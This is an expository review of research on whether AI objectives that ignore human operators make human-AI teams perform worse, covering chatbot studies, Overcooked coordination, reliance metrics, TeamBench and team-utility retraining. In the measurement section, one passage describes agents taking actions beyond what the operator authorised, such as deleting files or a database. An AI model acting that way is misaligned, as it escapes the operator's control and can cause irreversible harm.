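# Do AI objectives that ignore human operators make human-AI teams perform worse?

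## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. A doctor who reads a scan with diagnostic software is part of one, as is a programmer who checks a coding agent's work. Developers mostly train and select the AI for how well it does the task on its own. Researchers have used very different methods to study whether this makes the team perform worse, and the question is still open.

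Medical chatbots are an everyday example of a capable system that can work poorly with people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten short descriptions of an illness each. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some could consult a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot), either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their usual sources at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

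Information was lost in both directions between people and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that will help users or just widen the gap between the models' knowledge and what users get from it.

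The claim to be tested is that a human-AI team performs worse than it otherwise would when the AI's developers choose an objective that ignores the operator, meaning the person who works beside the AI, makes decisions using its advice or supervises it. Such a task-only objective is a training or selection target that scores the AI's own output, or its play with copies of itself. An operator-aware objective scores the result that the AI reaches together with a person, real or modelled. Bean and colleagues did not test this claim, since they had no chatbot trained for use by worried laypeople to compare with the three they tested.

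### Where developers leave the operator out

An AI objective can most obviously ignore the operator in its reward or loss, the number that training pushes up or down. A classifier usually learns by minimising log-loss, which penalises it for giving the correct answer a low probability. Log-loss doesn't depend on whether a person will believe the answer, check it or override it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) replaced log-loss with a loss that accounts for the person's own accuracy and effort, and argued that the most accurate system isn't necessarily the best teammate.

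But even when the reward is entirely about the team, developers can leave out the operator through the partner model, which is the training process's assumption about how the other player behaves. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so it assumes a partner who plays as it does. Self-play produced systems that beat expert humans at Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to explain why that success may not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the AI heads for the branch worth 8 to both players, but the human takes a wrong turn and both get 1, the worst possible result. The human's mistake helps the AI when they are opponents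 but hurts both when they are partners, and it hurts more if the AI planned on perfect play.

A team can fail even when no member makes a mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Robots that learn together settle at random on left or right, and either works, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it never trained with, and zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first encounter. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) described how self-play produces specialised conventions that new partners do not share, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

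Much of this research uses Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Two players move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players the same 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The researchers scored play over 400 steps. The five original kitchens make coordination hard in different ways. In Cramped Room the players easily collide. In Forced Coordination neither player can serve a dish alone, and in Counter Circuit players do better to pass onions across the counter than to carry them around it.

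Carroll and colleagues wanted to train an agent with a more human-like partner. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a network to predict from the state of the kitchen what a person would do next. A program like this, which behaves somewhat like a person and takes a person's place in training or testing, is called a human proxy. They made two proxies from separate halves of the recordings. One was the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for the human at test time, so that the agent could not simply memorise how its test partner behaved.

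The self-play agent and the agent trained with the proxy earned the same points for the same soup. They differed mainly in their training partners. There were two smaller differences: the researchers tuned the training settings separately, and in four of the five kitchens the proxy-trained agent began in self-play and moved to the proxy gradually. A team reward therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has taken the operator into account, because in self-play the team is two copies of one program.

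Finally, the test a developer uses to choose among finished systems can leave out the user, as exams do. Bean and colleagues scored the three models in their study on medical licensing questions about the same conditions as their patient scenarios. Several times, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Simulated users add a partner to the test, but that partner may be too easy to work with. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict how people had done on it.

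The same problem affects tests of AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. One widely used benchmark, τ-bench, has an LLM play a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people in the customer's role with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. They supplied all their details up front and rarely pushed back when the agent got something wrong, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate could shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which LLM played the customer. A developer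 who selects agents on such a test is using a kind of operator-aware objective, but one that assumes operators are more cooperative than real users are.

### Worse than what?

"The team performs worse" is incomplete without a baseline, and writers on the subject use different ones. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be the result when person *h* works with system *a*, and let *U*(*h*) and *U*(*a*) be the results each gets alone. Let *a*₁ be a system trained on a task-only objective and *a*₂ its counterpart trained on an objective that also accounts for the operator.

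| Comparison | Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, AI with an operator-aware objective | *U*(*h*, *a*₂) − *U*(*h*, *a*₁) | What the task-only objective costs the team |
| Person alone | *U*(*h*, *a*₁) − *U*(*h*) | Whether having the AI helps the person |
| AI alone | *U*(*h*, *a*₁) − *U*(*a*₁) | Whether having the person helps the AI |

Only the top row tests the claim. In an invented example, a person working alone gets 70 cases out of 100 right, an AI working alone gets 90, and together they get 80. It would be correct to report that AI assistance helps people, and also that people drag the AI down, but these three scores don't show whether the AI's objective was at fault. If retraining the AI with the operator in mind would raise the team's score to 86, the objective was at fault. If the team would still score 80, the problem is something else, perhaps the interface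 or people's reluctance to take advice from a machine.

This matters because the comparison with the AI alone produces the most quotable results. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews the field and reports that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone in judgement and decision tasks, but tend to gain from working together in content creation. Such a shortfall is a reason to look for a cause, but it does not identify one. The comparison can also overstate how well the AI would do alone in practice. In the chatbot study, the models working alone received a complete, well-written case description, which in real life somebody has to supply. Using the AI alone is also not always an option, because the law may forbid full automation of a decision, as Bansal and colleagues point out.

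The direct comparison must keep the people, the task and the interface the same, and ideally the training data and tuning effort too. Otherwise *a*₂ may perform better because somebody built it more carefully.

### Joint action, advice and supervision

The answer may also depend on how the work is arranged. In joint action, the person and the AI act at the same time in the same space, as in the cooking game Overcooked. The AI's best move depends on what the person is about to do, so a wrong model of the person does damage immediately, and the person can't review the AI's choice before it takes effect. A task-only objective would therefore probably hurt most here. But people adapt, and a player who learns that the AI always delivers soup by one route can keep out of its way.

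When an AI gives advice, the person makes the decision, so the AI's accuracy affects the result only through the person's choice to accept or reject its output. The person can make two kinds of error, over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output). If people accepted everything, the team would score exactly what the AI scores, and a task-only objective would be the right one. The case for an operator-aware objective depends on people being selective and on the AI's training being able to affect how well they select.

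When a person supervises an AI, its work goes ahead unless they intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a distinction between a person in the loop, without whom the process yields no output, and a person on the loop, who stands outside the process but can stop, change or override what it produces. Someone who makes a decision using an AI's advice is in the loop, while a supervisor is on the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes more roles. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any point. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs consent, and an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), software developers are already moving toward supervision, from writing code to setting goals for agents, judging the results and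 stepping in when necessary.

When the AI does nearly all the work, its own competence largely determines the average result, and an objective that ignores the supervisor may do little harm on most days. The harm would come on the rare occasions when the system fails and somebody has to notice, so it could easily fail to show up in an average score.

A finding about one kind of human-AI team is weak evidence about another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five types and doubted that insights transfer freely between them. The human-AI teams in these papers included a person and an AI using facial recognition to decide who may enter a restricted building, and two people flying a photographic reconnaissance mission with an AI as the third crew member.

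### What each kind of evidence could establish

With a mathematical model, researchers can prove that a better AI sometimes makes a worse team. They can also specify the exact conditions, such as how accurate the person is, how much time or effort checking takes, and when the person accepts advice. The proof doesn't show how often those conditions hold, and its conclusions depend on how accurate the model's assumptions about people are.

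Training experiments with simulated partners can establish cause, because the experimenter can change the training partner and keep everything else the same. But they establish it only for programs. Unlike a person, a human proxy of the kind Carroll and colleagues used does not learn during the game. The reason for a gain can also be unclear. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) traced most failures between separately trained Overcooked agents to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A partner moves a little differently, and the agent ends up in a situation it never saw in training. An agent that trained with a human proxy might therefore do better because it saw more variety, whether or not the proxy resembled a person.

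Experiments that randomly assign people to one AI or the other come closest to a direct test, if the two systems differ in little besides their objective. Some researchers now test the same agents with both human proxies and real people, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) did. Participants in the randomized experiments are often new to the task and work with the AI only briefly, so the results may not hold for operators with years of practice.

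Studies of AI at work have the advantage of realistic conditions. If an employer gives an assistant to some staff and not to others, the difference in their performance shows how much the assistant helps in that job, but not how its training objective affects the result. To test the claim, the employer would have to deploy two versions of the assistant, one trained on an objective that accounts for the human operator and one trained on an objective that doesn't.

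Accident investigations can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how a system that did not account for its operator contributed to an accident. They are the best source on rare failures, which experiments are usually too small to catch. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators do not study uneventful days, and they cannot show that a system with a different objective would have prevented the accident.

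## How team performance and team failures are measured

### Scores for the whole team

The simplest measure of a human-AI team is its joint score, *U*(*h*, *a*), the result the person and the AI achieve together, averaged over tasks and usually over people. In Overcooked, this is the points from the soups the pair delivers, and in a diagnosis task, the share of cases they get right. An employer or a patient will usually care about this number most, but it doesn't show how the pair achieved the result. A pair in which the agent cooks every soup while the person stands in a corner can score as high as a pair that splits the work. Diagnostic software may leave a doctor's accuracy unchanged but halve or double the time a diagnosis takes.

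Two other measures compare the joint score with each member's score alone. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, *U*(*h*, *a*) − *U*(*h*). Synergy is its gain over the better of the two members, *U*(*h*, *a*) − max[*U*(*h*), *U*(*a*)], and a value below zero is called negative synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both measures to 106 experiments. It illustrates the difference between them with *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which ran the same experiment on three tasks with 225 participants. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for all three tasks, but two of them had very different results.

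| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On fake reviews, the team shows both augmentation and negative synergy. Reviewers were 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The first comparison is relevant to a manager deciding whether to give reviewers the tool, and the second to one deciding whether to keep the reviewers. Neither figure shows whether the AI had the wrong objective, because Cabrera and colleagues varied what they told participants about the AI's behaviour, not how the AI was trained.

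The bird task also shows how much synergy depends on the person. The AI alone was equally accurate in the bird and review tasks, but human help raised accuracy on the birds and lowered it on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Synergy also depends on the choice of tasks. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, tested 45 experienced programmers on coding problems. AI models alone solved 0.67% of the problems, programmers alone solved 18.89%, and programmers with an AI assistant solved 31.11%. That is synergy of about 12 percentage points, but it results partly from how the researchers designed the problems. They kept a type of problem only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its sample versions and no other leading model they tried solved more than 10%. They also added tedious work that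 is slow to do by hand. Their result shows that some problems suit a team, but not how often such problems come up in ordinary programming.

### Playing with strangers

Augmentation and synergy both need human participants. The cross-play score is a cheaper test for agents that act alongside a partner. Take agents from *N* separate training runs, and let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average score when agent *i* plays with agent *j*. The self-play score is the average of *J*(*i*, *i*). The cross-play score is the average over all pairs of different agents:

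Cross-play = [1 / *N*(*N* − 1)] × Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), summed over *i* ≠ *j*

The robots that settle at random on swerving left or right get 1 point for avoiding a crash and 0 for crashing. Their self-play score is 1, but their expected cross-play score is 0.5. The gap shows how much of their success depends on habits that a newcomer doesn't share.

A high cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with people, because the partners are still programs. If every training run produced robots that swerve left, their cross-play score would be perfect, but they would still hit a person who swerves right. A low score can also have a simple cause, such as one incompetent agent in the pool that lowers the score of every pair it joins.

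### Effort and shares of the work

Workload is the effort a task demands from the operator. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The simplest version averages the six ratings. People give the ratings after the task, so the score may not reflect a brief overload in the middle. A lower score also isn't always better, since a supervisor with nothing to do can stop paying attention.

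Each member's share of the work is hard to measure. One method divides the number of actions or subtasks a member completed by the team's total, but this can understate a member's contribution. In Overcooked, for example, a player who passes onions across the counter may be essential without ever delivering a soup. Another method is to remove a member and measure how much the score falls, so that the person's contribution is *U*(*h*, *a*) − *U*(*a*). But if either member could have finished the job alone, removing one doesn't change the score, and the formula gives both a contribution of zero.

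### Accepting and rejecting advice

When an AI gives advice, researchers can look beneath the joint score at individual decisions. The over-reliance rate, *o*, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person accepted, and the under-reliance rate, *u*, is the share of its correct outputs that the person rejected. Let *p* be the AI's own accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one, so

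team accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

For the fake reviews, *p* is 0.73 and team accuracy is 0.69. Many pairs of rates fit those numbers. Participants could have missed all of the AI's errors and overruled about 5% of its correct answers, or caught all of its errors and overruled about 42% of its correct answers. Joint scores, augmentation and synergy would be identical in both cases, even though participants would need to be more sceptical of the AI in the first case and more trusting in the second.

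The formula also shows that a team outperforms the AI alone only if the errors the person catches outnumber the correct answers the person overrules. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who overrules one in 20 of its correct answers must catch 19 in 20 of its errors for the team to match the AI alone.

Both rates count agreement as reliance, although a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer independently. Some experimenters have participants answer before they see the advice and then count how many switch. This separates reliance from independent agreement, but it also makes people think harder than they might at work. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that some experiments estimate accuracy from as few as 15 distinct images. An AI that is right 73% of the time would be wrong on about four of those images, and only those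 four could be used to measure over-reliance. In open-ended work, such as editing an AI's draft, people rarely accept or reject the whole draft.

### Failures under supervision

For an operator who supervises an AI, the important measures concern what happens when the system makes errors. The missed-error rate is the share of the system's errors that the operator should have caught but didn't. It resembles the over-reliance rate, except that it should count only errors the operator had the information and time to notice. Otherwise, errors hidden by the interface would count as the operator's failures. Researchers can plant errors they know are detectable, but if they plant many, participants learn to expect them and become more alert than a real supervisor would be.

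Takeover time runs from the system's request for help until the operator has control. If the system gives no warning, takeover time starts at the failure, so it also includes the time the operator takes to notice. The share of operators who take over before the deadline is more useful than the average time. For example, if a car gives six seconds' notice, the mean takeover time could be three seconds even though one driver in 20 needs eight. Neither measure covers the quality of the takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and steer the wrong way.

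Researchers can measure an operator's awareness of what the system is doing by pausing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking questions. The score is the share of correct answers. The questions could reasonably cover the four things that Tong says team members need to understand in common: the task, the system and its limits, what each member is good at, and who is supposed to do what. However, an operator may know that something is wrong and still fail to act, and each pause interrupts the work the researchers are trying to observe.

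An override is correct if the system was wrong and incorrect if the system was right. Dividing correct overrides by all overrides measures how often operators were right to intervene. But an operator who intervened once, correctly, would get a perfect score even after missing 50 other errors, so researchers should also report the rate of missed errors. They should check the outcome too, since an operator can correctly reject a bad answer and replace it with another bad one.

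Finally, researchers can count the actions an AI agent takes beyond what the operator authorised, or measure the share of runs with at least one such action. Somebody first has to write down what the operator authorised. An instruction to tidy up a folder, for example, doesn't settle whether the agent may delete files. A plain count also gives a stray temporary file the same weight as a deleted database. The joint score can miss unauthorised actions, or even rise because of them, if the agent finishes the task in a way the operator would have forbidden.

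### Why averages can mislead

A team's average score gives every case the same weight, but some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose a team using one system makes a small mistake in 5% of cases, each causing 1 unit of harm. A second team, using a different system, makes a small mistake in 2% of cases and a disastrous one, causing 1,000 units of harm, in 0.1%. The second team is more accurate, at 97.9% against 95%, but its expected harm per case is 0.02 + 1 = 1.02 units, about 20 times the first team's 0.05.

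Researchers would have trouble measuring rare team failures by experiment. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run studies of how access to an LLM changes what people can do. The median study had 110 participants. If each participant did one task, a study of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 3,000 tasks.

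Larger samples help, and researchers can also put operators in situations where the system is likely to fail and report those results separately from the average. This shows how operators cope with a failure, but not how often it would occur in normal use.

### How developers test systems now

Developers mostly use automated tests that involve no operator. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, interviewed eight AI experts and studied the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot. Teams could easily apply automated metrics at scale, but human evaluation took a lot of time, so they used it selectively, particularly when the metrics disagreed with what they saw in operation. The chatbot's first prototype often gave answers that differed from how support staff solved problems, and the engineers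 redesigned it. The sample is small and consists of people who build applications, so the findings may not apply to the companies that train the underlying models.

Human uplift studies, which Paskov and colleagues asked experts about, do include human participants. Of the 16 studies the experts discussed, 15 randomly assigned participants to an LLM-access group or a control group. This design measures augmentation, not the effect of the AI's training objective. In seven of the studies, the researchers were at least partly interested in worst-case misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where a more effective human-AI team is more dangerous.

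Little is known about how AI companies run these studies internally. Paskov and colleagues tried several times to recruit experts from industry, but only one took part. For proprietary or security reasons, the experts did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published.

### Proposals to test the team

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that these habits steer the whole field. Researchers conventionally call a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human baseline, so developers build systems that replace people. The paper recommends scoring human-AI teams as well, with three groups of metrics:

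- Team task performance covers the quality and novelty of the results, the time and resources they took, and how stable performance is across conditions.
- Human-centric outcomes include what the person learned, how much mental effort the work took, whether they relied on the AI appropriately and whether they felt in control.
- Collaborative fluency covers the cost of communicating, mutual understanding, responsiveness to the partner and recovery from mistakes.

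This is a list of measures, without formulas or a rule for combining them. Kulveit and colleagues would weight them by the type of work. For decision support they would emphasise the quality of overrides, and for supervision the error detection rate and whether people can sustain their attention. They would use standalone tests for basic screening, simulated people while a design is changing quickly, and real participants only when a system is close to deployment.

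They also sketch a first experiment, which would compare four ways of fixing real software problems: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working together live, and a person and an AI working at different times. The researchers would record the problems solved, the time taken, correct and incorrect overrides, and the participants' unaided skill before and after. The experiment would be a good test of augmentation and synergy, but it has no condition for comparing training objectives.

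Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, had already proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task jointly. (A centaur is half human and half horse.) The designer of such an evaluation must specify who the person is, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. A summary of the project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics:

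*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

Here *Y* is the team's performance with model *i*, *K* is the model's budget of tokens (the chunks of text it processes) or computing power, and *L* is minutes of human time. The person alone scores *f*ᵢ(0, *L*), and the AI alone scores *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0). The derivative ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*L* is the value of one more minute of the person's time.

Unlike the plain joint score, the formula distinguishes between two teams that score equally when one used an hour of a specialist's time and the other used five minutes. Researchers could also use it to compare two models that differ only in their training objective, at the same *K* and *L*. But this is still a proposal, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own centaur evaluations are in preparation.

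### TeamBench and its human pilot

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 851 types of software and data tasks, though most of its results concern teams made up entirely of AI agents. It splits the work into three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor writes the code, and a verifier approves or rejects it. The operating system blocks each agent from files outside its role, so the team has to pass information along to succeed.

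The researchers measure how well it does so with a Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI):

TNI = (*S*_team − *S*_restricted) / max(0.05, *S*_solo − *S*_restricted)

*S*_solo is the score of one agent with full access, and *S*_restricted is the score of one agent that can't read the full requirements. If these scores are 0.8 and 0.4 and the team scores 0.7, the index is 0.75, which means the team closed three quarters of the gap between the two agents. An index of 1 means only that the team matched a single agent with full access, so the index doesn't measure synergy, despite its name.

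Kim and colleagues give two examples of what a summary score can conceal. On 155 tasks, the AI teams beat a solo agent by only 0.5 points on average. But when the tasks are split into fifths by the solo agent's score, the teams scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the lowest fifth and between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower in each of the top three. In a separate comparison, teams passed 42.7% of runs when the roles were only instructions and 40.5% when the operating system enforced them, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet enforcement cut verifiers' attempts to edit the executor's code from 256 to 72.

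The AI verifiers also performed poorly, approving 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automated grader. That rate excludes runs where the verifier gave no verdict. Counting those runs as non-approvals lowers it to 22.3%.

The human pilot covered 40 sessions with 18 people, who worked alone, in teams of three people, or as the verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor. In the 17 sessions with AI teammates, the median participant spent three minutes and took two recorded actions. Participants approved the work in 16 of these sessions, but the grader passed it in only four, so participants approved at least 12 of the 13 submissions that the grader failed.

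The pilot can't establish that this is severe over-reliance, although it looks like it. The strict pass mark included a software test that the researchers could not fully reproduce when they regraded the work. On average, the mixed sessions met 79% of the grader's checks. The teams of three people approved all 11 of their submissions, none of which passed the strict grader, so over-approval wasn't limited to work by AI. Volunteers with nothing at stake may also click through faster than professionals would. The researchers' analysis plan excludes mixed sessions under five minutes from comparisons of outcomes, and nine of the 17 lasted less than three minutes.

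### Objections to testing teams

The most obvious objection to testing with people is that it takes more time and money. An automated test can run overnight, whereas a study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and payment, and may finish after the model is out of date. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms, recruit crowds online, and run full studies only for systems near release. They also hope that simulated people will make early testing cheaper, but concede that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias. This limitation is important because Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers were much more cooperative than real ones.

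People also differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes scores noisy. To deal with this, researchers usually use larger samples and designs in which each person works under every condition. Kulveit and colleagues add that an AI's ability to adapt to different people is itself worth testing. They think skill at working with AI is a particularly important difference, and that researchers should learn to measure it first. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies measure how well people use an AI today, but safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

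Published results may depend on how much opportunity participants had to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn this way. Because the reanalysis compares different studies, other differences between them could explain the result, but it is still a reason to be careful with scores from a single short session.

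Poor repeatability is a harder problem, because a company can update its model halfway through a study and members of the control group can open a chatbot in another window. Researchers can fix the model version and monitor the control group, but they can't erase a participant's memory of the first attempt before a second. Results from studies without people may not be repeatable either. When Kim and colleagues reran 27 combinations of AI models on the same tasks with different random seeds, the rankings barely agreed between runs, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.28.

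The field of human-computer interaction has tested measures of trust, workload and shared awareness, but they rely on questionnaires and trained observers, which don't scale to a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote entries. Kulveit and colleagues think researchers will need substitutes taken from activity logs, and must check that these measure what they are supposed to before training an AI on them. TeamBench's pilot suggests that quick approval by the user, though a tempting substitute, would be a bad measure of teamwork.

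## Mathematical models of when a better AI makes a worse team

Theorists have modelled teams in which a person and an AI act together, teams in which the AI advises the person, and systems that divide cases between the two. In all three, optimizing the AI for the task alone can make the team perform worse, but for different reasons.

### Acting together

In Carroll and colleagues' two small games, a human blunder raises the AI's score from 3 to 7 when the players compete and cuts it from 8 to 1 when they cooperate. The AI's plan guarantees a minimum score only in the competitive game, which is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. There, the AI can choose the move whose worst possible result, *v*, is best. It then gets at least *v* against anyone, because an opponent's mistakes can't push its score below *v*, though it may miss chances to exploit a weak opponent.

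In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same score, so the AI plans for the best joint result. The plan guarantees nothing if the partner doesn't follow it. Suppose we add a safe branch to the cooperative game, which pays both players 5 whatever the human does. Let *q* be the probability that the human takes the right turn on the risky branch. The risky branch is then worth, on average,

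8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q*

The AI should choose the risky branch only if *q*, the probability that the human turns correctly, is at least 4/7, or about 57%. An AI that assumes a perfect partner sets *q* to 1 and always chooses the risky branch. This does no harm with a human who turns correctly 90% of the time, because the risky branch is then worth 7.3 points on average and the other branch is worth 5. With a human who turns correctly 30% of the time, the pair averages 3.1 points instead of 5.

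A wrong partner model therefore lowers the team's score only if it changes what the AI does. Making the AI more skilful wouldn't recover the lost points, because it already plays its own part perfectly.

### Advice that a person can accept or ignore

Bansal and colleagues modelled a classifier that recommends an answer with a confidence score. The person can accept the answer, which takes no time or effort, or ignore it and solve the case, which takes time and effort valued at λ. A person who solves a case is right with probability *a*. A correct decision earns 1, and a wrong one loses β, which is at least 1.

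| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

The model assumes that the person takes the AI's confidence, *p*, at face value and picks whichever option has the higher expected utility. Accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. The person accepts when

(1 + β)*p* − β ≥ (1 + β)*a* − β − λ

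which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

The person follows the AI's advice only when its confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is higher when the person is good at the task or when errors are more serious, and lower when the work is tedious. Below it, the person solves the case alone, so the AI's accuracy there doesn't affect the team's performance. Log-loss doesn't account for this, so training with it pushes the classifier to improve on those cases as well as on the cases where the person will rely on it.

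Take a person who never errs (*a* = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The threshold is 0.75. An accepted answer is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, and a case the person solves is worth 0.5. Here are two invented models, each with accurate confidences, on 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases above the threshold | 60 at 0.95 | 75 at 0.95 |
| Cases below the threshold | 40 at 0.70 | 25 at 0.50 |
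| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85% | 83.75% |
| Utility from accepted advice | 60 × 0.90 = 54 | 75 × 0.90 = 67.5 |
| Utility from cases the person solves | 40 × 0.50 = 20 | 25 × 0.50 = 12.5 |
| Team utility | 74 | 80 |

Although Model B is less accurate, the team performs better with it. It does no better than a coin toss on its 25 uncertain cases, but nobody uses those answers.

All of model B's advantage comes from saved effort. The team with model A gets 97 decisions right on average and the team with model B gets 96.25, so model A is better on joint accuracy alone. The result also depends on λ, the penalty for effort. If λ is below 0.1, the person solves every case and the models tie. Between 0.1 and 0.9, model B is better. Above 0.9, the person is so reluctant to do the work that accuracy on uncertain cases matters again, and model A is better.

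A developer would like both model A's accuracy on the hard cases and model B's larger number of confident predictions. The two goals conflict only if the classifier is too simple to achieve both. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that must separate two classes with a straight line. Tilting the line moves one cluster of cases out of the uncertain strip beside the line but puts another cluster on the wrong side. A more flexible classifier could bend the boundary around both clusters.

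### What happened when the classifiers were retrained

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise expected team utility, using the same values of *a*, λ and β as above, and compared them with classifiers trained on log-loss. They used four real datasets, which covered German credit applications, credit-risk assessments from the scoring company FICO, criminal reoffending, and hospital deaths recorded in the medical database MIMIC. They also used two artificial datasets, one of which, Scenario1, they built to resemble the straight-line illustration. On each dataset they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

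A new classifier is unsure about nearly everything, and while the person is solving every case, small changes to the classifier don't affect the team's performance. Training therefore had no signal for how to improve the classifier. To avoid this problem, the researchers started from the classifier already trained with log loss.

They scored the results in two ways. Expected utility is calculated from the classifier's confidence in the true answer. Counted utility (which they call empirical utility) applies the payoff table to the actual outcomes. Each entry in the table below shows the log-loss classifier's result, followed by the retrained classifier's.

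| Classifier | Data | AI accuracy | Expected utility | Counted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Linear | German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Linear | MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Linear | Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Linear | Moons (artificial) | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
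| Linear | Scenario1 (artificial) | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Network | FICO | 0.725 → 0.481 | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 |
| Network | German credit | 0.752 → 0.716 | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 |
| Network | MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.880 | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 |
| Network | Reoffending | 0.674 → 0.506 | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 |
| Network | Moons (artificial) | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
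| Network | Scenario1 (artificial) | 1.000 → 0.900 | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 |

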